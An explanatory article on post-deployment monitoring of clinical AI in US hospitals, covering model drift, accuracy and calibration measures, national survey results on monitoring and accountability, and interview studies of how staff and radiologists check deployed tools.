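# How hospitals monitor clinical AI after deployment: ad hoc practice and the shortage of oversight infrastructure

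## What monitoring a clinical AI tool involves

Clinical AI is software that uses statistical or machine-learning models in patient care. Examples include tools that score the risk that a patient on a ward will get worse overnight, mark a possible bleed on a brain scan, or draft the note for an outpatient visit. Post-deployment monitoring means checking such a tool repeatedly once it is in routine use, with someone responsible for acting on the results.

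American hospitals adopted these tools quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 81% used some kind of AI in 2025. Hospitals that used AI reported more than nine uses on average, from a list of sixteen. Monitoring has not kept pace with adoption, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe it as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Most research on monitoring is American, and its findings should be applied with some care elsewhere because other countries regulate medical software and pay for hospitals differently.

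### The tools and where they come from

Almost every AI tool a clinician encounters is either predictive, producing a risk score or a classification for a patient, or generative, producing new text.

Risk scores have the longest history in hospitals. The software estimates the probability of an event from data in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient-record system. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed a fairly typical one, a deterioration score at a large Russian medical centre. It uses vital signs, recent laboratory values, medication orders and nursing documentation to estimate a patient's chance of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Ward staff see the score and a list of patients above a set threshold. In the 2025 American survey, 70% of hospitals used AI for predictions of this general sort about inpatients.

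Image readers analyse a scan for a particular abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain, and 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images. Radiology also accounts for most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised for sale. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 614 radiology devices among the 792 authorised from 2023 to 2025, though they note that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted.

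Ambient scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recording of the visit, are the newest type of tool and already the most common, found in 73% of hospitals. Chart assistants summarize the existing record for the next person who needs it. A third of hospitals used one to prepare the handover between nursing shifts, and about as many used one to write discharge summaries.

A hospital can get any of these from its EHR vendor, from a third-party company, or from its own staff, and most hospitals that use AI draw on at least two of these sources. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% used models from the EHR vendor, 68% from third parties and 55% models of their own. For generative AI the third parties led with 85%, against 61% for EHR vendors and 29% for self-developed tools. ("Self-developed" probably flatters the hospitals a little. The survey's analysts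 think it mostly means commercial models that staff have adapted, for instance by rewriting the instructions.)

A tool's source matters for monitoring because a hospital that built its own score can inspect the code, while one that bought a score has to rely on the vendor to disclose updates. Tools built in-house come mainly from large organisations. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models. Among the smaller hospitals are critical access hospitals, which have a special status under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines them as having fewer than 25 beds and standing at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

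### Testing before launch, and why it expires

A tool normally goes through several checks before clinicians rely on it. The developer tests the model on old patient records or scans. If the tool counts as a medical device, the FDA reviews it, but many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the agency's authority (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026). The hospital then decides whether to use the tool, usually through a governance committee, which approves AI tools and may oversee them afterwards.

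Careful hospitals add a stage just before launch, which El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) call "deployment-proximal" in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*. They include the silent trial in this stage. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients, but its output is hidden from the people treating them. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an example using PACS-AI, software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models. Its developers used it to introduce a model called CathEF into the cardiac catheterisation laboratory in steps, first silently, then on the clinicians' screens, then in monitored use.

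Local evaluation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients and data, before or after launch. It is separate from these stages, though people often confuse it with monitoring. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the national survey of US hospitals uses the term to cover accuracy checks, bias checks and post-implementation monitoring, so long as the data are local. A hospital that tested a sepsis score on last year's admissions, liked the result and never checked again has therefore done local evaluation but no monitoring.

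Clinical AI tools need monitoring after approval because an approval reflects how one version of a model performed on one set of data, and both the model and the data can change. The FDA wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers mostly evaluate AI devices with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which can establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

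Drift is the usual term for a change over time in patients, data or clinical practice that can alter how well a model performs. During the coronavirus pandemic, for example, hospitals began using new diagnosis codes in ICD-10, the standard coding system. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how unchanged models trained on earlier codes performed worse from 2020 onwards because the mix of codes and the relationships between them had shifted.

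*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, lists new laboratory tests among the causes of data shift. If a hospital replaces one blood test with another that reports on a different scale, the model keeps producing scores, but the number it receives no longer means what it meant in the training data, or the field may be empty. This change happens overnight, while an ageing population shifts the data over years, which a single follow-up test of the model a month after launch would miss.

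Some researchers also use "drift" for a change of place. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift from "setting drift", which occurs when a model is used in a different kind of hospital from the one it was trained on. Temporal drift is the kind that needs monitoring, because setting drift exists from the first day and the remedy for it is local evaluation before launch.

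*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a generative tool can also behave differently because the vendor has updated the underlying model or the written instructions that steer it, or because the hospital has changed the record templates the tool draws from. Yet only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues.

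### What a hospital can watch

A hospital can check whether a deployed AI system is running correctly, whether its outputs are accurate, and whether it still benefits care. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) calls these system integrity, performance and impact, and Stanford Health Care organises its monitoring around them.

System checks are the easiest. They cover whether the software is running, whether its inputs are arriving, and whether scores appear on time for every patient on the ward. Missing and late data deserve more attention than they usually get. At the Russian centre, Kopanitsa tracked four tools and found that missing inputs became more common as predictions worsened, or before they did. A hospital can count blank fields the same day, but the outcome that would prove a prediction wrong may take weeks to reach the record.

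To check a tool's accuracy, someone has to establish what was true and compare the output with it. For a risk score, the comparison might be with whether the patient was transferred to intensive care. For an image reader, it could be with a radiologist's final report. An AI scribe's note has no single correct version, so a reviewer has to compare it with the recording and look for omissions and invented details.

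A tool can be accurate without providing any benefit. If a deterioration alert fires correctly but always an hour after the nurses have called the doctor, it only adds noise. To find out whether the alert helps, the hospital needs to know what staff did after it fired and whether patients fared better. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that evaluating models against outcomes such as deaths or readmissions takes a lot of time, data integration and analytical skill.

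*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers track drift and system stability, while the hospital evaluates whether the tool is safe in its own workflow. This division makes some sense because the developer sees the software and the hospital sees the patients, but each could assume that the other is checking.

### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration alert silently on 1,000 admissions, so the software records which patients it would flag but no one on the ward sees the results. It flags 100 patients. Of the 1,000, 50 deteriorate, and the software had flagged 40 of them.

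| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of the patients who deteriorated that the alert caught, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The alert missed ten patients, and a nurse answering it would find a false alarm three times in five.

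Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the alert classified correctly, is nearly useless here. This alert's accuracy is 93%, but an alert that never fired would have an accuracy of 95%.

Improving one of the two better measures tends to worsen the other. If the hospital lowers the threshold for an alert, it will catch more of the ten missed patients but will almost certainly raise more false alarms. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If only 25 patients in 1,000 deteriorate the following year, and the alert catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else, the positive predictive value falls from 40% to about 25%, even though the model is no worse at telling patients apart. Whoever reads the monthly figures needs to know this before attributing a drop to the software.

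It also matters that staff in the example can't see the alerts. If they could, they might prevent the deterioration an alert predicted, and the record would then show a false alarm. Researchers call this confounding by intervention.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe performance at a single threshold, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) describes how well the scores rank patients overall. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The example contains 47,500 such pairs of patients (50 times 950), so an AUROC of 0.82 would mean that the scores put about 82% of them in the right order. AUROC cannot be calculated from the table, because the table shows only how many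 patients crossed the threshold, not their scores.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which patients deteriorate. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling a set of small predicted risks, for example, would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but it would push far more patients over a fixed threshold. Statisticians often summarise calibration as a slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

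The calibration of Kopanitsa's deterioration score worsened before its AUROC changed much. Before launch, the AUROC was 0.82 and the calibration slope was 1.01. During the first six months of use, the AUROC was 0.81 and the slope 0.88. After that, they fell to 0.78 and 0.71. Nobody had changed the model, the definitions of its inputs or its alert threshold, but more of the input values were missing when it ran. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which vendors often quote, would have seen almost no change in the first six months.

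### Ad hoc and structured monitoring

Knowing which measures to use does not ensure that anyone computes them. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, an informatics chief at a major academic medical centre recalled an early rule to check each model at least once a year. That was better than nothing, and it is fairly typical of ad hoc monitoring, in which someone checks a model when they have time or when a clinician complains, and the response to a bad result depends on who did the check.

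The recommendations of Joyce and colleagues and of Keyes and colleagues overlap enough to give a usable test of the alternative. Monitoring is structured when a hospital has all five of these:

- an AI inventory, meaning a central list of the tools in use
- a named owner for each tool
- a schedule for the checks
- thresholds that trigger a response
- someone with the authority to pause the tool

Monitoring starts with an inventory of AI tools, because a hospital cannot check a tool it does not know it has, and vendors add AI functions to products already installed. A tool may have more than one owner. IHI reports that some organisations assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but one of them still has to be accountable for the result.

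The schedule and thresholds belong in a monitoring plan, which states what is measured, how often, who reviews it and what happens when a limit is crossed. A plan for the deterioration alert might, with invented numbers, require an analyst to recalculate sensitivity and positive predictive value every month, and the owner to investigate within a week if positive predictive value falls below 30% or more than 5% of laboratory values are missing. Hospitals largely have to choose these limits themselves. El Arab and colleagues surveyed 25 reviews of the field and found that the reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but that thresholds for action were weakly standardised.

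Authority to pause a tool is the easiest of the five to leave vague. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who holds it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the tool for the patient at hand, suspending it across a unit, and judging it safe to switch back on. Different people may well make these decisions. Joyce and colleagues add that the hospital needs a substitute workflow ready, since a ward that depends on an alert cannot simply lose it mid-shift.

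A thorough approval process does not by itself provide monitoring. Bryan Health, one of the organisations that Joyce and colleagues profile, has five specialist groups to assess proposed AI tools, each with its own twelve-question review, but when they wrote it was still defining its criteria for oversight after launch. Those criteria are part of the oversight infrastructure, which consists of the standing staff, data systems, inventories, procedures and authority that make monitoring routine. The effort can vary with the risk. Joyce and colleagues accept that user feedback and a periodic review may be enough for a low-risk tool. A scheduling aid with an owner, a quarterly check, a limit on complaints and an off switch would therefore count as routinely monitored, but a sepsis alert that a skilled analyst checks only when she has time would not.

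## What hospitals report in national surveys

The main national figures on AI monitoring in American hospitals come from one annual information technology survey, run by the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body. The AHA sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks for it to be completed by the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. The federal Office of the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP) has funded the survey, and ASTP staff wrote or co-wrote most of the analyses of the answers about AI.

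The AHA added questions about predictive models in 2023. The analyses cover non-federal acute care hospitals, so they exclude federal hospitals for veterans and the armed forces.

| Survey year | When hospitals answered | Hospitals answering | Response rate | Published results on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | March to August | 2,547 | 58% | Use, accuracy testing, bias testing |
| 2024 | April to September | 2,253 | 51% | The same, plus monitoring and accountability |
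| 2025 | April to October | 2,351 | 55% | Use and sources of AI |

Each year, between 42% and 49% of hospitals did not answer the survey. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the hospitals missing from the 2023 and 2024 surveys were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts correct for this by weighting the responses, so that a small rural hospital that answered also stands in for similar ones that did not.

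### Local testing in 2023

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published one of the first national analyses, using answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). That means about 40% of all hospitals in the analysis had tested models for accuracy and 29% had tested them for bias.

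The share of hospitals that test their models depends on how many models a hospital must test to be counted. The AHA asked what share of a hospital's models had undergone each kind of evaluation, with the options all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". Chang and colleagues, who analysed the same survey for ASTP, found that 63% of hospitals using models had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias. Nong's figures are so close to these that they almost certainly count only the hospitals that chose "all" or "most". Including hospitals that tested some or few of their models raises the shares to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, so McDill's summary that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias is too harsh.

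Local testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a health system. In Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers say that hospitals that build models are more likely to test them because the two tasks take similar skills. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to test locally than those using them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that some hospitals wrongly regard administrative models as low-risk.

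The AHA first asked hospitals about evaluating AI after launch in 2024. Only one year of national data on monitoring has been published, so it cannot show a trend. ASTP's web page has caused some confusion about the date. The text describing its chart assigns the monitoring result to 2023, but according to the note under the chart, the 2023 questionnaire did not ask about monitoring.

### Two monitoring rates from one survey

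By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their EHR. Chang and colleagues report that 79% of these hospitals carried out "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" for at least one model, and 58% did so for all or most of their models.

| Share of predictive models monitored | Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| All or most | 58% |
| Some or few | 20% |
| None | about 3% |
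| Respondent did not know | 18% |

(The figure for "none" is what remains after subtracting the other published figures from 100%, and rounding accounts for the missing point.)

Later publications report the two rates separately. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of users conducted monitoring, while Huang and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 58.1%. Both figures come from the same hospitals' answers to the same question, though a reader who saw them in different places might conclude that researchers disagree or that one of them had found a decline. Because the underlying answers are the same, the 58.1% also does not independently confirm the 58%.

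The 58% figure is more useful for judging oversight, because a patient's risk depends on the model in use on their ward, and a hospital that monitors "some" of its models may well have left that one out. Even "most" is a loose standard, since respondents counted models without regard to how dangerous a failure would be. Many of the models were administrative, with 61% of users applying predictive AI to billing and 67% to scheduling. A hospital that monitored six of its ten models but not its sepsis alert could truthfully answer "most".

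Hardly any hospitals said they monitored nothing. Nearly all the hospitals outside the 79% were among the 18% whose respondents did not know. If all of that 18% monitored all or most of their models, the share of hospitals doing so would rise from 58% to 76%, and if none did, it would stay at 58%. The true figure is probably closer to 58%, since an IT chief would usually know if the hospital had a working inventory and regular reports.

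*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a third analysis of the 2024 answers, reports a slightly lower rate, with 53.3% of 1,752 hospitals using predictive models monitoring most or all of them. Unlike Chang and colleagues, the study included hospitals whose predictive models run outside the EHR. Its authors suggest that these hospitals have invested less in using models routinely. Including them probably explains most of the difference between the two rates.

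The same study found that 32.6% of users did none of the three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring) for most or all of their models. Its discussion section describes this as almost a third of hospitals following none of the practices, which overstates the result. The group includes hospitals that evaluated some of their models. It must also include many that answered "don't know", because the hospitals that answered "some", "few" or "none" are too few to account for the whole group.

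What share of all American hospitals, then, monitors most of its predictive AI? Multiplying the share that used it by the share of users that monitored all or most models gives

0.71 × 0.58 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

The estimate is based on counting "don't know" answers about monitoring as "no" and assuming that hospitals unsure whether they used predictive AI, which Chang and colleagues excluded from the 71%, resemble the rest. It also depends on the weighting to make up for the half of hospitals that did not respond. Under the broader definition of a user, the estimate is also 41%, since 76.3% of hospitals used predictive models of some kind and 53.3% of those hospitals monitored most or all of their models.

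The remaining 59% includes about 29% of all hospitals that had no predictive AI in their EHR to monitor. The other 30% used it but did not report monitoring most of it.

The 41% figure probably overstates routine monitoring. The AHA asked about "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that tested a model once, a month after launch, could answer yes. It could do so without a schedule, a threshold, or anyone with the power to act on a bad result.

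Testing for accuracy and bias, which the AHA asked about in both years, became more thorough. The share of users that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, while the share that tested at least some hardly changed. Hospitals that already tested a few models seem to have begun testing more of them, although the set of hospitals answering also changed between the two years.

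### Who is accountable

The AHA also asked in 2024 who was accountable for evaluating models, and let respondents tick as many answers as applied. Most ticked several.

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Hospitals using it, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support or other committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
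| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Overall, 74% of hospitals named more than one entity, and 38% named four or all five. Chang and colleagues view this fairly favourably, comparing it to the "three lines of defense" that banks use for their quantitative models, in which the staff who run a model, a separate risk team and the internal auditors each check it. On this view, a department head who notices odd alerts and a committee that reviews the monthly figures could each catch the same fault.

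The comparison with banks holds only if the parties do different jobs. A bank's auditor checks whether the risk team did its work. The AHA did not ask hospitals how they divided the work, or who would make the final decision if the committee wanted a tool switched off and the department wanted to keep it. If a hospital hasn't settled these questions, each party can reasonably assume that another is monitoring the tool. Staff in one interview study described this situation as a "responsibility vacuum".

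About 97% of respondents could name someone accountable for evaluation, yet 18% could not say whether any monitoring took place. This suggests that a hospital can have a responsible committee on paper without its IT chief hearing what the committee found. But the gap might reflect what the respondent knew more than what the hospital did, especially as IT staff were the group least often accountable. The answer options for who is accountable also overlap. If a chief medical information officer chairs an AI committee made up of department leaders, the hospital could tick three boxes for the same group of people.

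Chang and colleagues do not report a comparison of monitoring rates between hospitals with one accountable party and those with four, which would help settle the question.

### Which hospitals monitor

Monitoring varied widely between types of hospital. In the following table, the first two columns of figures come from Chang and colleagues. The last column multiplies them to estimate the share of all hospitals in each group that both used predictive AI and monitored all or most of it in 2024.

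| Hospital group | Used predictive AI | Users monitoring all or most models | Estimated share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% | 31% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% | 14% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% | 53% |
| Critical access | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Market-leading EHR vendor | 90% | 63% | 57% |
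| Any other EHR vendor | 50% | 49% | 25% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% | 56% |

Monitoring varies more with system membership than with hospital size. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the largest were 12 percentage points more likely than the smallest to monitor most of it, while system members were 24 points more likely than independent hospitals. This may be because hospitals in a system can share one monitoring team, while an independent hospital has to find its own analyst. Most independent hospitals had no predictive AI, but 62% of those that had it did not report monitoring most of it.

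These comparisons are unadjusted. Critical access hospitals are small by definition and often rural and independent, so the rows partly describe the same hospitals. Huang and colleagues separated the factors statistically, but only for adoption. With other characteristics held constant, system membership raised the likelihood of using machine learning by 26.8 percentage points, using a leading EHR vendor by 20.6 points and large size by 15.2 points. It is not known whether these factors follow the same order for monitoring.

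The vendor result is consistent with the 2023 finding that hospitals relying on their EHR vendor's models tested them less. The 2023 analysis grouped hospitals by who had built their models, while the table groups them by whose record system they use. In 2024, 56% of hospitals using the system of the market leader, Epic, also had models of their own, compared with 38% of those using other systems, and hospitals that build models are more likely to test them.

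For-profit hospitals reported by far the highest rate of monitoring, at 81%, and almost identical rates of accuracy and bias testing, at about 83% each. They may be more diligent, but it is at least as likely that a few corporate offices answered for many hospitals. The share of for-profit users with self-developed models fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, and hospitals are unlikely to have made that change one at a time. If one person at a chain's head office reported monitoring for fifty hospitals, the survey would count all fifty as monitoring. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the 1,620 hospitals in the 2024 sample that belong to systems, whose answers provide less independent information than 1,620 separate answers would.

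### Newer adoption figures and the 2026 questionnaire

AI use kept growing in 2025. Behind the overall rate of 81%, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. (One passage of their paper gives 66% for predictive AI. The table and the conclusion both have 69%, and 66% is the share of hospitals that used both types, which may be how the slip arose.)

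The share of hospitals reporting generative AI integrated with the EHR roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper describes a 2025 rate of 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% includes separate tools, which the AHA did not ask about in 2024.

For predictive AI, the same comparison shows an apparent fall in the share of hospitals with EHR-integrated models, from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. So many hospitals are unlikely to have removed their models. The AHA had changed the answer options, and the analysts counted "don't know" as non-use in 2025, whereas the earlier analysis had excluded it. Tracking monitoring from year to year carries the same risk, because a change of wording can move a national rate by more than most real changes would.

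Richwine and colleagues report no monitoring rates from the 2025 survey, and no one else appears to have published any. The latest national figures on monitoring therefore date from mid-2024, when fewer than a third of hospitals had generative AI in their EHR. Those figures cover only predictive models, so these surveys provide no national monitoring rate for ambient scribes.

In the 2024 answers, generative AI was hardly more common at hospitals with good monitoring habits than at others, which gives some reason to worry about its spread. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, 40.4% of the hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 39.4% of those that did not. Use varied far more by EHR vendor, with 48.8% of Epic's customers already using generative AI, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's.

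Of the hospitals that monitored most of their models, 39.4% had not yet adopted generative AI but planned to within a year, compared with 17.5% of the rest. The study then looked only at hospitals that had adopted it or planned to within the year, and adjusted for their other characteristics. In this group, hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have adopted it already than those that did just one. The authors suggest that some hospitals were waiting for better evidence. The pattern fits that explanation, but a survey at one point in time cannot confirm it.

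The next round of the survey should fill part of the gap. The American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire covers generative AI separately for the first time in this context, with the same three items on accuracy, bias and monitoring. Its example of accuracy for a generative tool is "usefulness of generated text", which is much vaguer than the sensitivity and specificity it mentions for predictive models. A clinician may find a note useful even though it contains an invented symptom, so two hospitals could answer this item differently about the same AI scribe.

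Other new questions are also relevant to monitoring. Hospitals are asked what share of their tools they have information on, covering development, testing and intended use. Without this information, it is difficult to know what to check a tool against. Hospitals are also asked about agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, and about specific tools in routine use, such as sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans. If researchers can link those answers to the monitoring question in the AHA's data, they could finally see whether hospitals with a sepsis alert monitor more than hospitals that only predict missed appointments.

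The monitoring item has changed slightly, to "evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". The added words make it clearer what hospitals might monitor, but a hospital can still answer yes after checking only one of the three, once. There is no question on how often hospitals check a model, what method they use, what result would make them act, or who can switch a tool off.

### What one executive's answer can show

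A chief information officer is well placed to say which software the hospital runs, reasonably well placed to say whether a monitoring process exists, and less well placed to say whether it works. The person who recalculates a model's sensitivity each quarter may work in a quality department or a research group, and the chief information officer may know only that a committee meets.

Survey respondents may be far removed from the people who monitor the models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Someone who does not know who built a model is unlikely to know how well it has performed since. The 2026 questionnaire requires respondents other than the chief information officer to say whether that officer has reviewed the answers, but it has no similar question about the people who do the monitoring.

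In 2024, 46.7% of users reported all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models and 32.6% reported none, leaving only about a fifth in between. This split may mean that evaluation is a general capability that a hospital either has or lacks, but it could also result from busy respondents ticking the same column for every question. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records such as monitoring reports or committee minutes, which the survey does not collect.

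Hospitals are also more likely to overstate their monitoring than to understate it, since few executives want to report that nobody checks a tool such as a sepsis alert. Huang and colleagues list this social pressure among the weaknesses of their adoption data, along with faulty memory and differing ideas of what counts as machine learning. The problem is probably worse for monitoring, because the term is vaguer than adoption and claiming to do it reflects better on a hospital.

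Non-response may also inflate the national estimate of 41%. Weighting corrects for characteristics that analysts can measure, such as size and location, but not for interest in AI. If hospitals with monitoring to report were more likely to respond, the half that did not respond would monitor less than their size and location predict. Every ten points of that shortfall would lower the national estimate by about five points.

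The survey's finding that independent hospitals monitor less than system members is more reliable than any single percentage it reports. If executives at both kinds of hospital exaggerate to a similar degree, both rates are too high, but the gap between them remains. The finding applies to American hospitals, and these surveys offer no basis for estimating the gap in other countries.

Some later writers have drawn conclusions that the survey's questions don't support. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review by Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), repeats the 58.1% and adds, citing Huang and colleagues, that most of the hospitals that did monitor "lacked continuous drift detection". Huang and colleagues' article gives the monitoring rate but no result on drift detection, and the AHA had not asked about drift in its questions on predictive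 AI. The review makes a similar mistake with the 2023 survey, citing Nong's analysis for the claim that all monitoring was sporadic, although that survey had no question about monitoring.

The claim about drift may still be true, because continuous detection needs automated data feeds and someone to read the results, and most hospitals probably do not have both. But these surveys have not measured it, and the 2026 questionnaire does not mention drift either.

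## What staff describe in interviews

Interviewers can ask what a survey answer of "most models" means in practice. Kellie Owens, Zachary Griffen and Lasya Damaraju of New York University did so for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, published in September 2025. By "responsibility vacuum" they mean that several professions help introduce AI tools but nobody claims the job of maintaining them, so the work happens inconsistently or not at all. The phrase is the researchers' own, and nobody they quote uses it.

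### The responsibility vacuum study

The researchers interviewed 21 people: ten clinical informaticists (specialists in the data and software behind patient care), five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nineteen worked in the United States, and all 21 did some academic research. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals from other interviewees (snowball sampling).

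Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked staff how AI figured in their work, which uses looked promising or difficult, and what they thought about safety, governance, maintenance and bias. The team stopped interviewing when further interviews produced no new themes.

Griffen and Damaraju then labelled passages of the transcripts by topic and settled disagreements by discussion. The team used abductive analysis, going back and forth between the interviews and existing theory to refine an explanation. This method suits a search for causes, but it means part of the explanation came from sociology rather than from the interviewees.

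Owens also leads the development of a "Responsible AI" checklist and governance system at NYU Langone, a New York health system. This work gives her first-hand knowledge of the problem and some reason to think hospitals need such systems.

### What the monitoring consists of

The informatics chief who recalled the early rule of one check a year also said that, about five years before the interview, nobody monitored anything. By the time of the interview, the chief thought a yearly check was too crude. A physician-scientist at another large academic health system described an equally simple practice, in which the hospital deploys a tool, checks its performance at some later point, and compares the result with the originally published figures.

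A single later comparison with published figures would catch a tool whose performance had dropped sharply, but it could not show when the drop began. Published figures are also a poor baseline because they usually come from other hospitals' patients. If the tool does worse than published, it may have deteriorated, or it may never have worked that well locally. A hospital needs its own results from around the launch to tell which happened.

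The most technical account came from another informaticist, whose team calculates whether predictions are drifting, sets thresholds, and tries retraining the model when the predictions cross them. The informaticist said the predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on a Monday than on a Friday. A threshold set without accounting for this weekly pattern would raise an alarm every few days.

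Owens and colleagues add that the participants who described such procedures also called them "pie in the sky", so it is unclear how much of this was running. They found no structured, well-resourced maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions that were building AI themselves. (Their abstract is milder and has "few institutions" investing in structured oversight.)

One participant in the study, a computer scientist who had worked in a medical institution's IT department, recalled a non-AI laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The errors came to light only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Any risk score that used those results would have been wrong too, however good the model. Another participant, who works on AI governance, said that health care does a bad job of ongoing monitoring in general, which suggests that poor monitoring of AI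 mostly reflects a weakness health care already had.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* between April and June 2024, six in the United States and ten in Europe. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI at the time, although radiology has had AI longer than any other specialty. The main reason was that many of their projects were still in early validation and had not reached routine use.

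The usual method was to compare the AI's results on past scans with the radiologists' written reports by hand, which takes a lot of time. At one site, radiologists added a set code to each chest X-ray report so that a reviewer could match it to the AI's output without interpreting free text. Other departments collected doubtful cases in a separate folder of the image archive, or displayed QR codes that opened a feedback form for the local AI lead. Where a tool measured something, such as the outline of the heart, a professional checked and corrected the measurement, and the corrections went to a governance meeting.

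Only one radiologist, an American, described automating the comparison. Language-processing software extracts the diagnosis from each report and lists the cases where it differs from the AI's result. Two others distrusted this approach. A mismatch may be an error by the AI or by the software that read the report.

Much of this experience came from testing before launch, so the list reflects what radiologists know how to do more than what they do every month. It includes hardly any statistical methods for monitoring a tool's inputs or the spread of its outputs. Chow and colleagues think this may be because they interviewed only radiologists, or because governance groups lack people with the skills to use these methods.

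### Why an agree-or-disagree button is not enough

Some imaging tools have a button that lets radiologists record whether they agree with the AI's result. The button collects expert opinions for monitoring during normal work, but several of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed disliked it. One pointed out that not everyone clicks, and that those who do tend to click on the errors and skip the normal results. Another objected that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce radiologists' work, and clicking on every scan adds to it.

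The effect on the data can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. Radiologists click "disagree" on 60% of the errors, which makes 30 clicks, and "agree" on 10% of the 950 correct results, which makes 95. The apparent error rate is

30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24%,

while the true rate is 5%. Now suppose that in a busy winter the radiologists click on only 30% of the errors. The apparent rate falls to 15 ÷ 110, or about 14%, and the tool seems to have improved although nothing about it has changed.

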